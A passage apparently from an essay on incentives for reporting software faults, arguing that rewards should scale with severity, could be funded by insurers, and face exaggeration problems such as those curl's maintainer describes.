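Rewards for reporting rare harm therefore have to depend on how serious the fault is, and the money may have to come from someone other than the vendor. An insurer that covers a fifth of the law firms, including their liability to clients, would save $2,000 on average from a report of the disclosure, so it could pay the $700 that reporting costs the lawyer and her firm. But rewarding severity encourages people to exaggerate, and Stenberg complains that some of curl's reporters tried to make every flaw look critical. The insurer would need experts to check how serious each reported fault is.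 It would also have to promise not to raise the firm's premium because of the report, or the firm would have a new reason not to report.
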